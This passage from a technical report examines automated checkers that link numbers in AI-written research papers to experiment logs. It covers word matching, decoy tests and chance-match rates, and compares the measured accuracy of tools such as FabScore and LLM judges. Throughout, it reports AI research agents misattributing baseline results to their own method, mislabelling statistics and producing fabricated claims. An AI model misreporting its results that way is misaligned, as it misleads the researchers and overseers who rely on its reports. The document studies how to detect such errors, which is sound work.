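Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that counting exact words matched claims to entries better than comparing embeddings did. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even when their wording differs. They replaced their word score with the similarity between the embeddings of the claim's context and the entry's context, then tuned the threshold to give the same precision. The embedding version certified 21 of 129 labelled claims, with a recall of 0.21, while the original certified 57, with a recall of 0.54.

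The likely reason is that similar labels can describe different results. One agent reported an average error of 0.045, but its files labelled that value `rel_l2_std`, a standard deviation from a different run. A mean might be labelled `rel_l2_mean`, which differs only in its last part. An embedding of either label mostly captures that it refers to a relative error, whereas an exact comparison treats "std" and "mean" as different words. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested only one small, general-purpose embedding model, so a model trained on code and log files might do better.

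Matching exact words misses abbreviations. The log line `val_acc 0.8479` shares no words with "validation accuracy". A checker can fix this with a short list of equivalents, such as "acc" for accuracy and "val" for validation, without treating all similar words as the same. AggChecker, by Jo and colleagues, does something similar for database columns, whose names often run several words together. It splits each name into every possible piece and looks the pieces up in a dictionary. It also uses the words in the database's column descriptions, if there are any.

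### Why correct links get missed

Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the 37 missed claims mentioned earlier into three groups:

| Cause | Claims |
|---|---|
| The right entry won, but its score was just below 0.12 | 13 |
| The context matched, but decoys scored equally well | 6 |
| A different entry scored highest | 18 |

Crowded sentences caused most of the 13 low scores, because their extra words make the context longer. Suppose an entry has six words and shares two with the claim's context. If the context also has six words, the score is 0.26. If the sentence also describes other methods and datasets, and the context grows to 18 words with the same two shared words, the score falls to 0.10 and the claim fails.

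Giving more weight to words near the number would help. AggChecker does this by dividing a word's weight by its grammatical distance from the number. In "86.3% for the new method and 84.1% for the baseline", the same rule should give each method's name more weight for its own score than for the other.

The six claims that failed because of decoys were in dense grids of similar results. If a file contains the accuracy for a hundred values of a setting, all under nearly the same label, almost any number in that range will match an entry with a good context score. The checker then also needs the setting's value, which it should compare exactly and as a separate field, because "0.3" and "0.4" may be the only difference between two labels.

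In the largest group, the winning entry was usually from a log line, had a generic label or nearly duplicated the correct entry. Log lines score well because the entry for each number includes every word in its line. For example, if `baseline/train.log` contains `test accuracy 0.7012 mean loss 0.8411`, the entry for 0.8411 shares "baseline", "test", "accuracy" and "mean" with the claim about 84.1, even though 0.8411 is a loss. That entry scores 0.58, close to the correct entry's 0.62.

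Near-duplicates are harmless when they are copies of one measurement, since any copy identifies the right run. But if the team ran the baseline twice and both results round to 84.1, they are a problem because the labels may be identical too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried two other ways of scoring shared words and neither worked better, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from missing information rather than the scoring formula.

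### Narrowing the candidates

A checker can use some fields to rule out candidates. The research system in *AutoResearchClaw* compares each number only with values recorded for the same experimental condition, such as a particular method. If the review team had swapped the two methods' scores, a search of the whole folder would still find both numbers, but a search limited to the named method would find neither.

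This rule could catch some of the errors that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. In one paper, an agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the matching value, 0.99920, came from a baseline run. The two results may well have had similar labels, but the mismatch was in the method field.

To apply such a filter, the checker has to know which runs belong to which method. If the baseline's folder is called `exp_07`, for example, the checker has to get the method's name from the configuration. It can read the split from a metadata field if the script saved one. It shouldn't treat a missing field as a contradiction, or it will discard correct entries with incomplete labels.

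If no candidates pass the filters, the checker can drop the filters one at a time. Suppose the paper reports 84.1% as a test score and the only match for the baseline is a validation score. The checker can then report "found for the baseline, but on the validation split", which is more useful to the author than "no match". This match is still only a lead, because the value could match by chance, or the paper could be using "test" and "validation" loosely.

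Authors can also link claims to results themselves. The writing system that Meng and colleagues tested gives a log line for each number, so its verifier doesn't have to search for one. In *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026), a research agent writes a declaration for each claim that specifies its quantities, cases and scope. In one example, a paper claims that a measure called LCA distance predicts accuracy on four unfamiliar datasets better than ordinary accuracy does. The paper's table also includes a fifth dataset, which the claim explicitly excludes. The result is reversed on that dataset, with correlations of 0.582 and 0.980, so a program that used every row would wrongly mark the claim as false.

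Adding declarations to finished work is harder. Of 243 claims in 33 existing research records, 54 received a faithful declaration that connected them to reported evidence. Most of the others needed a different kind of check.

In ordinary papers, a table can supply context that the text leaves out. If the abstract reports 86.3% without naming the split, the checker can find 86.3 in the results table and use the cell's row label, its column header and the table's caption. *TableTale* (2026) describes a reading tool that uses language models to link each mention in the text to a cell, row, column or region of a table, based on shared words, numerical reasoning and the table's layout. A log checker would still have to confirm that the abstract and the table describe the same result.

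### Matching a whole row

Suppose the team ran the baseline, with all three seeds, on three occasions while adjusting its code. The folders are called `exp_03`, `exp_07` and `exp_11`, and every label inside them is the same. The paper's table gives the baseline a validation accuracy of 84.9, a test accuracy of 84.1 and a test loss of 39.6 (in hundredths). These are the mean results in each folder:

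| Folder | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| `exp_03` | 0.8487 | 0.8413 | 0.4021 |
| `exp_07` | 0.8489 | 0.8406 | 0.3958 |
| `exp_11` | 0.8462 | 0.8409 | 0.3961 |

No single cell identifies the folder. The 84.9 matches `exp_03` and `exp_07`, the 84.1 matches all three folders, and the 39.6 matches `exp_07` and `exp_11`. The wording is the same everywhere, so it doesn't narrow the choice. But if the whole row came from one set of runs, the folder must be `exp_07`, because only its results match all three numbers.

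A checker can automate this by counting how many of the row's cells each set of runs reproduces. This takes little computing and also catches rows that mix results from different runs. If the paper had printed 84.6, 84.1 and 40.2, a checker that treated the cells separately would accept the row because each number has a match somewhere, even though no single set of runs matches all three.

Each extra matching cell makes a coincidence less likely, but correlated cells help less than independent ones. If an unrelated set of runs had a one in ten chance of matching each of three independent cells, it would match all three one time in a thousand. Accuracy and loss tend to improve together, so a set of runs that matches on one is more likely to match on the other. Cells that measure very different things, such as accuracy and memory use, provide stronger evidence.

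Table columns also help, because all the cells in a column should have the same metric and split. Suppose a table lists test accuracies for five methods, and each one matches an unexplained value called `score_2` in a different results folder. `score_2` is almost certainly the test accuracy, and the checker can use that to help identify the folder for a sixth method it wasn't sure about.

AggChecker applies the same principle by using the easy claims in an article to resolve the difficult ones. BriQ applies it in two steps. It first uses a classifier to score each possible pair of a number in the text and a table cell, based on clues such as shared words, units, values and decimal places. It then builds a network of the numbers and their remaining candidates, and uses random walks through it to choose the links jointly.

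The single-set rule has exceptions. A table may report speed from a separate timing run, or have a column for each dataset, which normally means separate training runs. In these cases, the checker should require the runs to share a code version and the relevant settings instead of a folder. If a row still doesn't fit any one set, the author should look at it before anyone calls it an error.

### Letting a language model choose

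A language model can use clues that are hard to write as rules, such as a comment in a configuration file or a sentence three paragraphs earlier. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the context of each claim and the three best-matching entries, and asked whether the claim was traceable. The model recognised nearly all the traceable claims, but it accepted 19 of the 47 values that came from the wrong source.

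The model's input showed that the values matched, which may have made it accept plausible labels too readily. It also could not choose the right entry if that entry wasn't among the three it received.

One possible remedy is to hide the numbers from the model, as CEDAR does when it checks claims against databases. The model would receive "On the test split, the baseline reaches a mean accuracy of x%" and a list of files and labels without their values. It would choose the entry that should contain the answer, or reply that none fits, and a program would then compare that entry's value with the one in the paper. For the review team, the model should choose `mean_test_accuracy`, and the program would find 0.8406. If the writer had typed 81.4, the model could still choose the same entry, and the program would report the mismatch. This way, the model would have to search many more labels, so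 the checker should first narrow the list to the runs of the method named in the sentence.

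## How often does a wrong number match a log by chance?

Suppose the baseline's 84.1% in the review team's paper was invented. A checker might still find a log entry that rounds to 84.1, because large logs contain many numbers. The chance of this depends mostly on how many logged values are close to 84.1 and how wide a range the checker accepts.

### Counting chance matches

The expected number of chance matches is the number of entries per unit of value, multiplied by the width of the accepted interval:

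expected matches = (number of entries / range they cover) × width of interval

Suppose a log has 10,000 values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 (50% to 100%), or 200 per percentage point. A percentage printed to one decimal has a rounding interval 0.1 points wide, so an invented percentage in this range matches about 20 entries by chance.

If the expected number of matches is *m*, the chance of at least one is about 1 − e⁻ᵐ. The last column of this table shows how few values a log could have before an invented number's chance of a match rose above 5%:

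| Printed as | Expected matches | Chance of at least one | Largest log for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 200 | almost 100% | 2 values |
| 84.1% | 20 | almost 100% | 25 values |
| 84.06% | 2 | 86% | 256 values |
| 84.060% | 0.2 | 18% | 2,564 values |

Real scores are rarely spread evenly. A model's accuracy changes little late in training, and different seeds and settings often give similar results. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 values are between 80% and 90%. An invented number in that range then matches about 80 entries at one decimal place and 0.8 at three. The chance of a match at three decimal places rises from 18% to 55%. Numbers outside the range match by chance less often, but an invented score is likely to fall inside it because a writer making one up will choose a plausible value.

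Duplicates have the opposite effect. If the 10,000 entries are 5,000 measurements that the script saved twice, the expected number of matches stays the same, but the matches come in pairs. The chance of at least one match at three decimals therefore falls from 18% to about 10%. An estimate of this risk should be based on the number of separate measurements.

### What each extra freedom costs

A log with only 100 accuracies, again spread evenly between 50% and 100%, seems much safer. An invented percentage with one decimal has an 18% chance of matching one of them. But checkers often try more than a direct comparison, and each addition multiplies the expected matches:

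| Freedom added | Factor | Expected matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.2 | 18% |
| Accept a full unit on each side instead of half | 2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Also try values stored as percentages | 2 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Also try averages over seeds | 3.2 | 2.6 | 92% |

The factor for percentages assumes that the log has as many unrelated numbers between 50 and 100 as between 0.5 and 1. Trying both scales can produce many more chance matches when the printed percentage is below 1%. In the log with 10,000 values, a printed error rate of 0.84% would match about 200 accuracies between 0.835 and 0.845.

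The factor for averages assumes that the 100 accuracies come from 20 groups of five seeds. Taking each group's mean adds 20 new values. Medians and best-seed accuracies add none, since they are already in the log. Allowing the mean of any three of the five seeds adds another 200, because each group has ten such subsets. The checker then compares the claim with 320 values instead of 100.

A percentage tolerance produces more chance matches than any of these. Accepting anything within 5% of a printed 86.3 gives about 17 chance matches in the small log instead of 0.2, and printing more digits doesn't reduce this.

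Differences match by chance even more often, because 100 values form 4,950 pairs. About 19 of them would differ by an amount that rounds to 2.2 points. If the checker also tried other formulas, about 14 pairs would give a relative gain of 2.2%, and 5 would give an error reduction of 2.2%. Finding two logged accuracies that differ by 2.2 points is therefore almost no evidence for the review team's claimed gain. The checker has to decide from the context which two scores to subtract before it looks at the result.

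Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. A checker can't make a printed number more precise, so it has to make fewer comparisons or require other evidence, such as matching words.

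### Testing a claim against decoys

Using the formula above requires knowing how a log's values are spread, which varies from log to log and even within a file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker avoids this problem by testing deliberately wrong numbers, called decoys, against the same log and measuring how often they match.

For the sentence "On the test split, the baseline reaches a mean accuracy of 84.1%", the procedure would be:

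1. Find the entries that match 84.1 and keep the best context score, which measures how many words an entry shares with the sentence. In the previous section, `mean_test_accuracy` scored 0.62.
2. Make ten copies of the claim with the number moved by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units of its last decimal place in each direction. Here the decoys are 83.1, 83.3, 83.5, 83.7, 83.9, 84.3, 84.5, 84.7, 84.9 and 85.1.
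3. Search for each decoy in the same log and score it with the same sentence, as if it were the real claim.
4. Count the decoys that score at least as high as the claim.

Suppose the file also contains the baseline's mean validation accuracy, 0.8489, under the label `mean_validation_accuracy`. The decoy 84.9 matches it and scores 0.43 because the label and path share "baseline", "mean" and "accuracy" with the sentence. This score is well above the checker's threshold of 0.12 but below the real claim's score of 0.62.

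Now suppose the writer had printed 84.9 by mistake. With only the threshold, the checker would certify it. But one of the decoys for 84.9 is 84.1, which matches the right entry and scores higher, so the claim fails. The checker catches this error only because the correct value happens to be one of the ten decoys. A correct value more than a point away, or an odd number of units away, would not have been a decoy.

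### Why the best possible rank is 1/11

The checker turns the count into a rank:

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of decoys)

With ten decoys, *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09, if none of them matches the log as well as the claim does. If one does, *p* is 2/11, or about 0.18. The checker certifies a claim only if *p* is at most 0.1, so the claim has to match better than all ten decoys. With eight decoys, the lowest possible *p* would be 1/9, or about 0.11, and no claim could pass.

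The 1 in the numerator counts the claim itself. If the printed number were wrong, it would be no more likely than any of the ten decoys to rank first among the eleven values. Leaving out both 1s would give *p* = 0 for a claim that beat all ten decoys, which would imply that a chance match was impossible.

The same formula appears in permutation tests, where researchers shuffle their data many times to see how often chance gives a result as strong as the real one. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) criticises software that reports p-values of zero for these tests, especially when researchers then correct for multiple tests. Many corrections multiply each p-value by the number of tests, which leaves a p-value of zero unchanged.

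A value of 1/11, by contrast, is too large to be strong evidence. For a paper with 147 claims, the simplest correction would require a *p* of at most 0.05/147, or about 0.00034, which would take at least 2,939 decoys per claim. The decoy test therefore works better as a filter than as strong statistical evidence for any single claim.

It also lacks the guarantee of a proper permutation test. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula gives an exact probability under conditions that include drawing the permutations at random in a particular way. The decoys are at fixed distances from the printed number, so *p* is only an approximate guide to the chance of a coincidence.

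### The precedent in protein research

Researchers who study proteins have used decoys for much longer. To identify the proteins in a sample, they break the proteins into short chains called peptides and measure the masses of each peptide's fragments. A program then compares these masses with those predicted from the sequences in a database and returns the best match. Elias and Gygi (2007) point out in *Target-decoy search strategy for increased confidence in large-scale protein identifications* that most such programs return a match even when the measurements can't be matched correctly. A search of a large log can also return a match for a number when there is no correct one.

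Researchers estimate how many matches are wrong by adding fake sequences to the database, usually made by reversing or shuffling real ones. *Current challenges in software solutions for mass spectrometry-based quantitative proteomics* credits the original proposal to Moore and colleagues, and the first detailed description for database searches to Elias and Gygi. Any match to a fake sequence must be wrong. If the database has equal numbers of real and fake sequences, a wrong match should be about equally likely to land on either kind. So if 1,000 matches to real sequences and 10 matches to fake ones score above some limit, about 10 of the 1,000 are probably wrong too. Researchers typically set the limit so that an estimated 1% to 5% of the matches to real sequences are wrong.

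Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't cite this work, and their method differs from it in two ways. They change the question and leave the data alone, whereas protein researchers add decoys to the data. They also judge each claim separately, while the protein method estimates the errors in a whole list.

A log checker could also estimate how many of the claims it certifies match the log by chance. Suppose a paper has 200 claims and the checker also tries one decoy for each. If it certifies 50 of the claims and 2 of the decoys, then roughly 2 of the 50 could be coincidences. This would give readers an error estimate for that particular paper without anyone labeling claims by hand.

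Protein researchers have also found that decoys can fail when there are too few of them or when their matches don't resemble ordinary wrong matches (*Observations from the Proteomics Bench*). Both problems apply to logs. Ten decoys give only a coarse rank, and decoys in a range with few or no logged values would make a coincidence look less likely than it is.

### How many wrong values get through

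To measure how often their checker accepts a wrong number, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 1,351 claims and moved each one up by seven units of its last decimal place. The rank test never uses this distance, so these were new wrong values for the checker. They then counted how many would pass under different rules:

| Rule | Wrong values accepted |
|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the result files | 87.4% |
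| Same, but ignoring bulk data | 71.7% |
| Bulk data ignored, context score of at least 0.12 | 18.9% |
| Bulk data ignored, claim beats all ten decoys | 3.8% |
| Context threshold and decoy test together | 1.3% |

The first figure is close to the 86% calculated earlier for a percentage with two decimals in a log of 10,000 values, although real claims and logs vary widely. If a paper contained 147 invented numbers, a plain search would find a match for about 128 of them, and the full checker would certify about 2.

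The decoy test accepts fewer wrong values than the 1 in 11 expected by chance. One reason is that a claim fails if its value and one of its decoys match log entries with equally good labels. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues dropped the context threshold and allowed one decoy to tie with the claim, the checker accepted 8.7% of the wrong values.

These figures are for wrong numbers that are close to the printed value and appear in otherwise accurate sentences, which is a fairly hard case for a checker. If an agent invented an entire experiment, its description would probably share fewer words with any log entry, so the context threshold would reject more of the numbers.

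### When a decoy is a real result

*Target-Decoy Search Strategy for Mass Spectrometry-Based Proteomics* (Elias and Gygi, 2010) relies on decoys that are necessarily incorrect. When a decoy number is checked against an experiment log, it is wrong for the sentence but may still match a valid result from a neighbouring experiment.

This happens in the dense grids mentioned in the previous section. Suppose the new method's accuracies for 100 values of a setting are all between 84% and 87%. If the paper correctly reports one of them as 85.3%, nearly every decoy from 84.3 to 86.3 will also match an entry with almost the same label. Because the decoys match as well as the claim does, the checker does not certify the claim, even though it is correct.

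A much sparser grid can cause the same failure. For a number with one decimal, the intervals of the ten decoys cover one percentage point in total. If the log has one similarly labelled result per point, the decoys will hit one on average and have a 63% chance of hitting at least one, so a correct claim would fail more often than it passed. Printing a second decimal would reduce the risk to about 10%, because the decoys would cover a tenth of a point. In the grid of 100 accuracies, however, the risk would still be 96% with two decimals.

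Moving the decoys further away would avoid some of these neighbours, but the decoys might then land where the log has fewer values. Comparing the setting's value as a separate field seems better, because it removes the neighbours for both the claim and its decoys.

Dense grids are part of the reason the decoy test rejects many correct claims. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' labelled sample, the test rejected 18 of the 103 claims that had passed the context threshold. Human annotators had judged 17 of those 18 to be traceable.

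### Real numbers in the wrong place

Decoys do little to catch misattribution. Of the 18 claims the decoy test rejected, only one was unsupported, and 7 of the 8 unsupported claims that had passed the context threshold also passed the decoy test. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the decoy test without the threshold, it accepted 16 (30%) of the sample's 53 unsupported claims, most of which were misattributed. That is far higher than the 3.8% for wrong values, although the sample contained extra certified claims, so it isn't the rate for a typical paper.

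A misattributed number can pass because it is in the log, often with a label that resembles the claim. For example, an agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the number came from a baseline run. The decoys would be 0.9990, 0.9994 and so on, and 0.9992 would match the log better than any of them unless another similarly labelled fidelity had one of those values. The highest decoy, 1.0002, couldn't match any fidelity because fidelities can't exceed 1, so numbers close to such a limit effectively have fewer decoys.

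The context threshold catches more misattributions than the decoy test but accepts nearly a fifth of the deliberately wrong values. Someone who trusts that the numbers came from real runs could use the threshold alone and certify more of the correct claims. If the numbers may well have been invented, the decoy test is worth using even though it leaves more correct claims uncertified.

### Making coincidences rarer

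The large log from the start of this section, with 10,000 evenly spread values, gives a rough comparison of the remedies. The figures are for numbers printed to one decimal unless the table gives another precision:

| Remedy | Expected chance matches |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Print a second decimal | 2 |
| Search only the right method, split and metric | 0.07 |
| Check one entry that the author named | 0.002 |
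| Match a row of three cells to a single set of runs | 0.00003 |

Printing another decimal is the simplest change, but it helps only if the metric is fine-grained enough. Accuracy on the 150 Spanish reviews can take only 151 values, so extra digits would hardly help distinguish runs. They can also make a result look more certain than the experiment supports, since the baseline's accuracy varies by about half a point between seeds. A checker that receives a finished paper can't add digits to it.

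The checker can search fewer entries by itself. The 0.07 figure assumes that the log covers 50 methods, three splits and two metrics equally, which leaves about 33 values for each combination. The system in *AutoResearchClaw* searches only the condition that a number describes, and it stores the mean, standard deviation and individual seed scores for each condition. With ten seeds, that would be 12 values for one metric.

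Filtering by method and metric helps less when the remaining values are close together. If the 33 baseline accuracies are all between 83% and 86%, an invented 84.1 still has about a two in three chance of matching one, while an invented 91.7 has none. Filtering therefore works better against numbers that are far off than against small exaggerations.

Joint matching looks best in the table because every cell must match the same set of runs. The calculation treats the 10,000 values as about 3,333 sets of three and assumes the three metrics are independent. Correlated metrics, such as accuracy and loss, would make coincidences more common, though usually still rarer than for a single cell.

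AggChecker, by Jo and colleagues, does a looser form of joint matching by using an article's easy claims to resolve the difficult ones. It needs the easy claims because it evaluates tens of thousands of candidate queries for a typical newspaper article, and many unrelated queries return a small count such as "one" or "four".

If the author names the source of each number, the checker doesn't have to search for it, but a loose tolerance can undo much of this advantage. Meng and colleagues' verifier accepts a 5% difference from the cited log line. If that line held a single accuracy, equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%, an invented 86.3 would have about a 17% chance of matching it. If the verifier accepted only values that round to 86.3, the chance would be 0.2%.

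Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a stricter version in which each number in a report must come with the name of its source file and a quotation from it, and a program compares the number with the quoted text. The checks flagged all 49 cases in which the report, the results file and the run log disagreed. In another 25 cases, Dong had made the result wrong in the same way in all three places. The checks flagged none of these because every number matched its source exactly. A language model that read the same material flagged 23 of the 25.

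## How accurate are existing checkers?

Measuring a checker's accuracy requires knowing which of a paper's numbers are supported. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand in the most detailed test so far of a program that links individual claims to logs. Other researchers have planted errors for a checker to find, or reviewed only the errors it reported. Most of them were evaluating tools they had built.

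### Labelling 256 numbers by hand

The 256 numbers came from 18 of the AI-written papers in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. For each one, an annotator saw the passage with the number highlighted and the three log entries that matched it best, and could also open other files. The annotator then chose one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | An entry gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
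| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | A setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Without the last row, there are 211 real claims, of which 53 are unsupported. The annotators never saw the checker's verdicts, and the researchers had fixed its main rules before anyone labelled a claim. The researchers also drew 72 of the numbers from eight papers they hadn't used to develop the checker.

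A second annotator independently labelled 48 of those 72 numbers and agreed with the first on 45, or 93.8%. Some agreement would happen by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected from how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In this test kappa was 0.89, which implies that the annotators would have agreed on about 43% of the numbers by chance.

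The labels have some weaknesses. Both annotators belonged to the research team. Kappa was only 0.75 until the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules, changing each to the label the second annotator had chosen. When the first annotator relabelled 20 of the earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source". The checker's precision may therefore be slightly lower than the published figures.

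### How well the checker confirms numbers

A plain search for the value accepted 208 of the 211 real claims, including 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. Its precision was 76%, hardly better than the 75% from accepting every claim.

The full checker, which also requires matching words and compares each claim with decoys, certified 85 claims. Of these, 78 were traceable (92% precision, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On the held-out papers, 27 of its 29 certifications were right.

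The checker certified 27 of the 46 traceable claims in the held-out sample, but the sample overrepresents certified claims, which inflates this figure, so the researchers weighted the results. For example, if a paper has 20 certified claims and 80 others, and the sample contains 8 of the certified ones and 12 of the others, each sampled certified claim counts as 2.5 claims and each of the others as 6.7. After weighting, recall on the held-out papers was 0.34 (interval 0.24 to 0.47). The checker certified 23% of all real claims and left the rest for a person to check.

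Looser rules raised recall on the held-out papers to 0.55 and lowered weighted precision from 0.95 to 0.89. They also accepted several times as many deliberately wrong values.

### Adding a language model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 label the claims. The model received the written labelling guide, the passage and the same three log entries as the annotators, but couldn't open other files. This comparison covers the 129 real claims not used to tune any method, 94 of which are traceable. The checker's recall is higher than 0.34 here because it is unweighted.

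| Method | Claims confirmed | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Full checker | 57 | 51 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Checker and model agree | 52 | 51 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The model and the checker had the same precision, but the model confirmed nearly twice as many claims and so made more mistakes (11 compared with 6). Across all 211 real claims, the model wrongly confirmed 19, all of them misattributed values, and the checker wrongly confirmed 7.

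The table also shows that the checker certified five claims that the model rejected, none of which was traceable. Requiring both to agree therefore removed five of the checker's six mistakes and kept all of its correct certifications. The model accepted another 50 claims that the checker hadn't certified, and 40 of those were traceable. A person could review these 50 first, since most need no correction.

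The numbers are small, and the interval for the combined precision is 90% to 100%. The two methods also aren't fully independent, because the checker's search supplies the entries that the model reads.

### FabScore looks for contradictions

Chen and colleagues designed the checker FabScore to find errors. Its coding agent first judges the claims that the code and any existing logs clearly support or contradict, then runs code only for the rest.

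The agent gives each claim one of six verdicts: "verified", "no code files", "insufficient evidence" or one of three kinds of fabrication. These are data fabrication, where the code uses different data from the paper; experiment fabrication, where it carries out a different procedure; and result fabrication, where it produces a different number. The word "fabrication" doesn't imply intent here, so a copying mistake would count as result fabrication.

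Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 6,978 claims in 144 papers. The papers came from three automated research systems and from a conference where AI was the main author of each submission. FabScore's agent verified 50.0% of the claims, reported fabrication in 21.2%, and couldn't settle the other 28.8%.

To test these verdicts, six people with AI research experience reviewed the fabrications that FabScore reported in 30 papers. Two people examined each one and agreed on a verdict. They did this for two coding agents:

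| | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications reported | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by people | 142 (98.6%) | 270 (80.1%) |
| Type of fabrication also right | 119 | 249 |

Most of Codex's mistakes were accusations without enough evidence. Of the 67 findings that people rejected, 54 concerned claims they thought were impossible to settle from the available files. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because it made fewer false accusations.

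The reviewers didn't search for fabrications that FabScore had missed, because finding them all by hand would have taken too long. Its recall is therefore unknown, but the comparison with Codex suggests it is low. In the same papers, Codex found 270 confirmed fabrications and Claude Code found 142. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in similar ways, Claude Code missed at least 128 of them, and its recall was at most 53%.

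Nobody checked FabScore's "verified" verdicts, which cover half of all the claims. The reviewers saw FabScore's verdict and explanation for each finding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

### Why 92% and 98.6% can't be compared

When Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker confirmed a claim, it was right 92% of the time. FabScore's 98.6% is instead the share of its flags that were correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker doesn't flag claims, and if the 126 claims it didn't confirm were treated as flagged, only 46 of those flags (37%) would be correct. FabScore also confirms claims, but no one has measured how often those confirmations are correct.

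The two checkers also apply different standards. Suppose the review team's code never tests the new method and instead writes 0.8634 to a file as `test_accuracy`. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker could certify the paper's 86.3% because the value and label match, but FabScore should report an experiment fabrication.

Precision also depends on what share of a paper's claims are supported. Suppose a checker certifies half of all supported claims and a tenth of unsupported ones. If 75% of a paper's claims are supported, 94% of the checker's certifications will be right. If only 50% are supported, 83% will be. A fair comparison would run both checkers on the same claims, with labels from people who hadn't seen either set of verdicts.

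### Tests that count missed errors

Researchers can measure a checker's recall by planting errors. He et al. planted 553 faults in the tables behind research claims, and their program detected all of them with no false alarms on 19 valid controls. Of two language-model judges given the same evidence, the one without a calculator detected 342 faults and the one with a calculator detected 319.

The program did less well on the 243 claims from existing research records, most of which lacked a usable declaration. It could decide only 40 and reported eight contradictions. Two were real errors in published papers, which their authors confirmed, but four came from mistakes in converting papers into the program's format. These results don't show how well the program would search raw logs, because He and colleagues tested claims against the papers' own tables.

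Tests with planted errors can also give a misleading false-alarm rate if the supposedly correct cases contain errors too. In Dong's test of source tracing, a language model flagged 12 of 74 reports that were meant to be correct. Eight of the 12 had real defects that Dong introduced by accident, such as a wrong unit label, so the false-alarm rate was about 5% rather than 16%. The rule-based checks flagged none of the 74. Models made all the ratings in this study, so no person confirmed these figures.

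*ReproBridge* (2026), a study of how to make research code reproducible, measured both false alarms and misses on errors that nobody had planted. Two people checked the outcomes of 409 tasks based on the original code of eight machine learning papers, and found 33 to be invalid. Two AI auditors judged the same outcomes:

| Auditor | Invalid outcomes found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
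| Codex | 26 of 33 | 3 | 89.7% | 78.8% |
| Claude | 20 of 33 | 4 | 83.3% | 60.6% |

Each outcome is for a whole task, so these figures may not apply to individual numbers in a paper. Tasks from the same paper can also share evidence, which makes the sample less informative than 409 independent cases would be.

The auditor in *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing machine learning papers, is closer to a log checker. It uses Claude Sonnet 5 to trace every number in an agent's report to the execution that produced it, and can recalculate scores from saved outputs. Three people graded 396 runs without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's verdicts on whether a result had been reproduced had an F1 of 0.82 against their grades. Only one person graded each run, so some disagreements may be human mistakes.

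A checker's accuracy also depends on how well the experiment's files are organised. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes a research system for scientists, planted errors among 50 claims from each of three systems, including its own. AI auditors found errors less reliably in the records of the other two systems, one of which kept everything in an unstructured folder. In one example from that system, all three auditors missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the validation split for both model selection and final evaluation.

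### A checker without an accuracy figure

*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source research system with a tool called `paper-claim-audit`. The tool starts a new conversation with a language model and gives it only the manuscript's LaTeX source, the raw result files and the configurations. It leaves out summaries by the agent that wrote the manuscript, because these could influence the audit.

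The instructions for *Paper Claim Audit*, a tool in Auto-claude-code-research-in-sleep, cover many of the problems described in earlier sections. The auditor must check whether a reported average is actually the best seed's result, count the runs behind it, recalculate percentage gains and accept only ordinary rounding. The instructions' sample summary, with 24 verified claims and two mismatches, is an output template, not a test result.

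Yang and colleagues haven't measured how often the tool is right. They report that one overnight run of the whole system on one paper removed some unsupported claims. They propose a controlled test with at least 12 paper drafts and three blinded raters as future work.

### A different judge gives a different pass rate

The verdict on a whole paper can depend on which model judges it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 benchmark papers with the same instructions and criteria as the official judge. Claude passed 12 papers, compared with the official judge's 6. It passed 7 that the official judge had failed and failed one that the official judge had passed.

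Random variation doesn't explain much of this. When a judge graded the same paper more than once, it gave the same answer on at least 93% of the individual criteria. The two judges agreed on 81% of the integrity criteria, with a kappa of only 0.38. Both marked most criteria as passed, so they would have agreed on about 70% by chance.

Small differences between judges have a large effect on the pass rate because a paper fails if it misses any one of about 18 integrity criteria. If a judge passed each criterion independently 90% of the time, 15% of papers would pass, compared with 40% if it passed each criterion 95% of the time. Claude failed 5.4 percentage points fewer criteria per paper than the official judge, so a doubling of the pass rate isn't surprising.

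Claude was most lenient towards papers by other Claude models, but the difference between vendors wasn't statistically significant. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files. Nobody reviewed their disagreements by hand, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

### When a judge and a checker disagree

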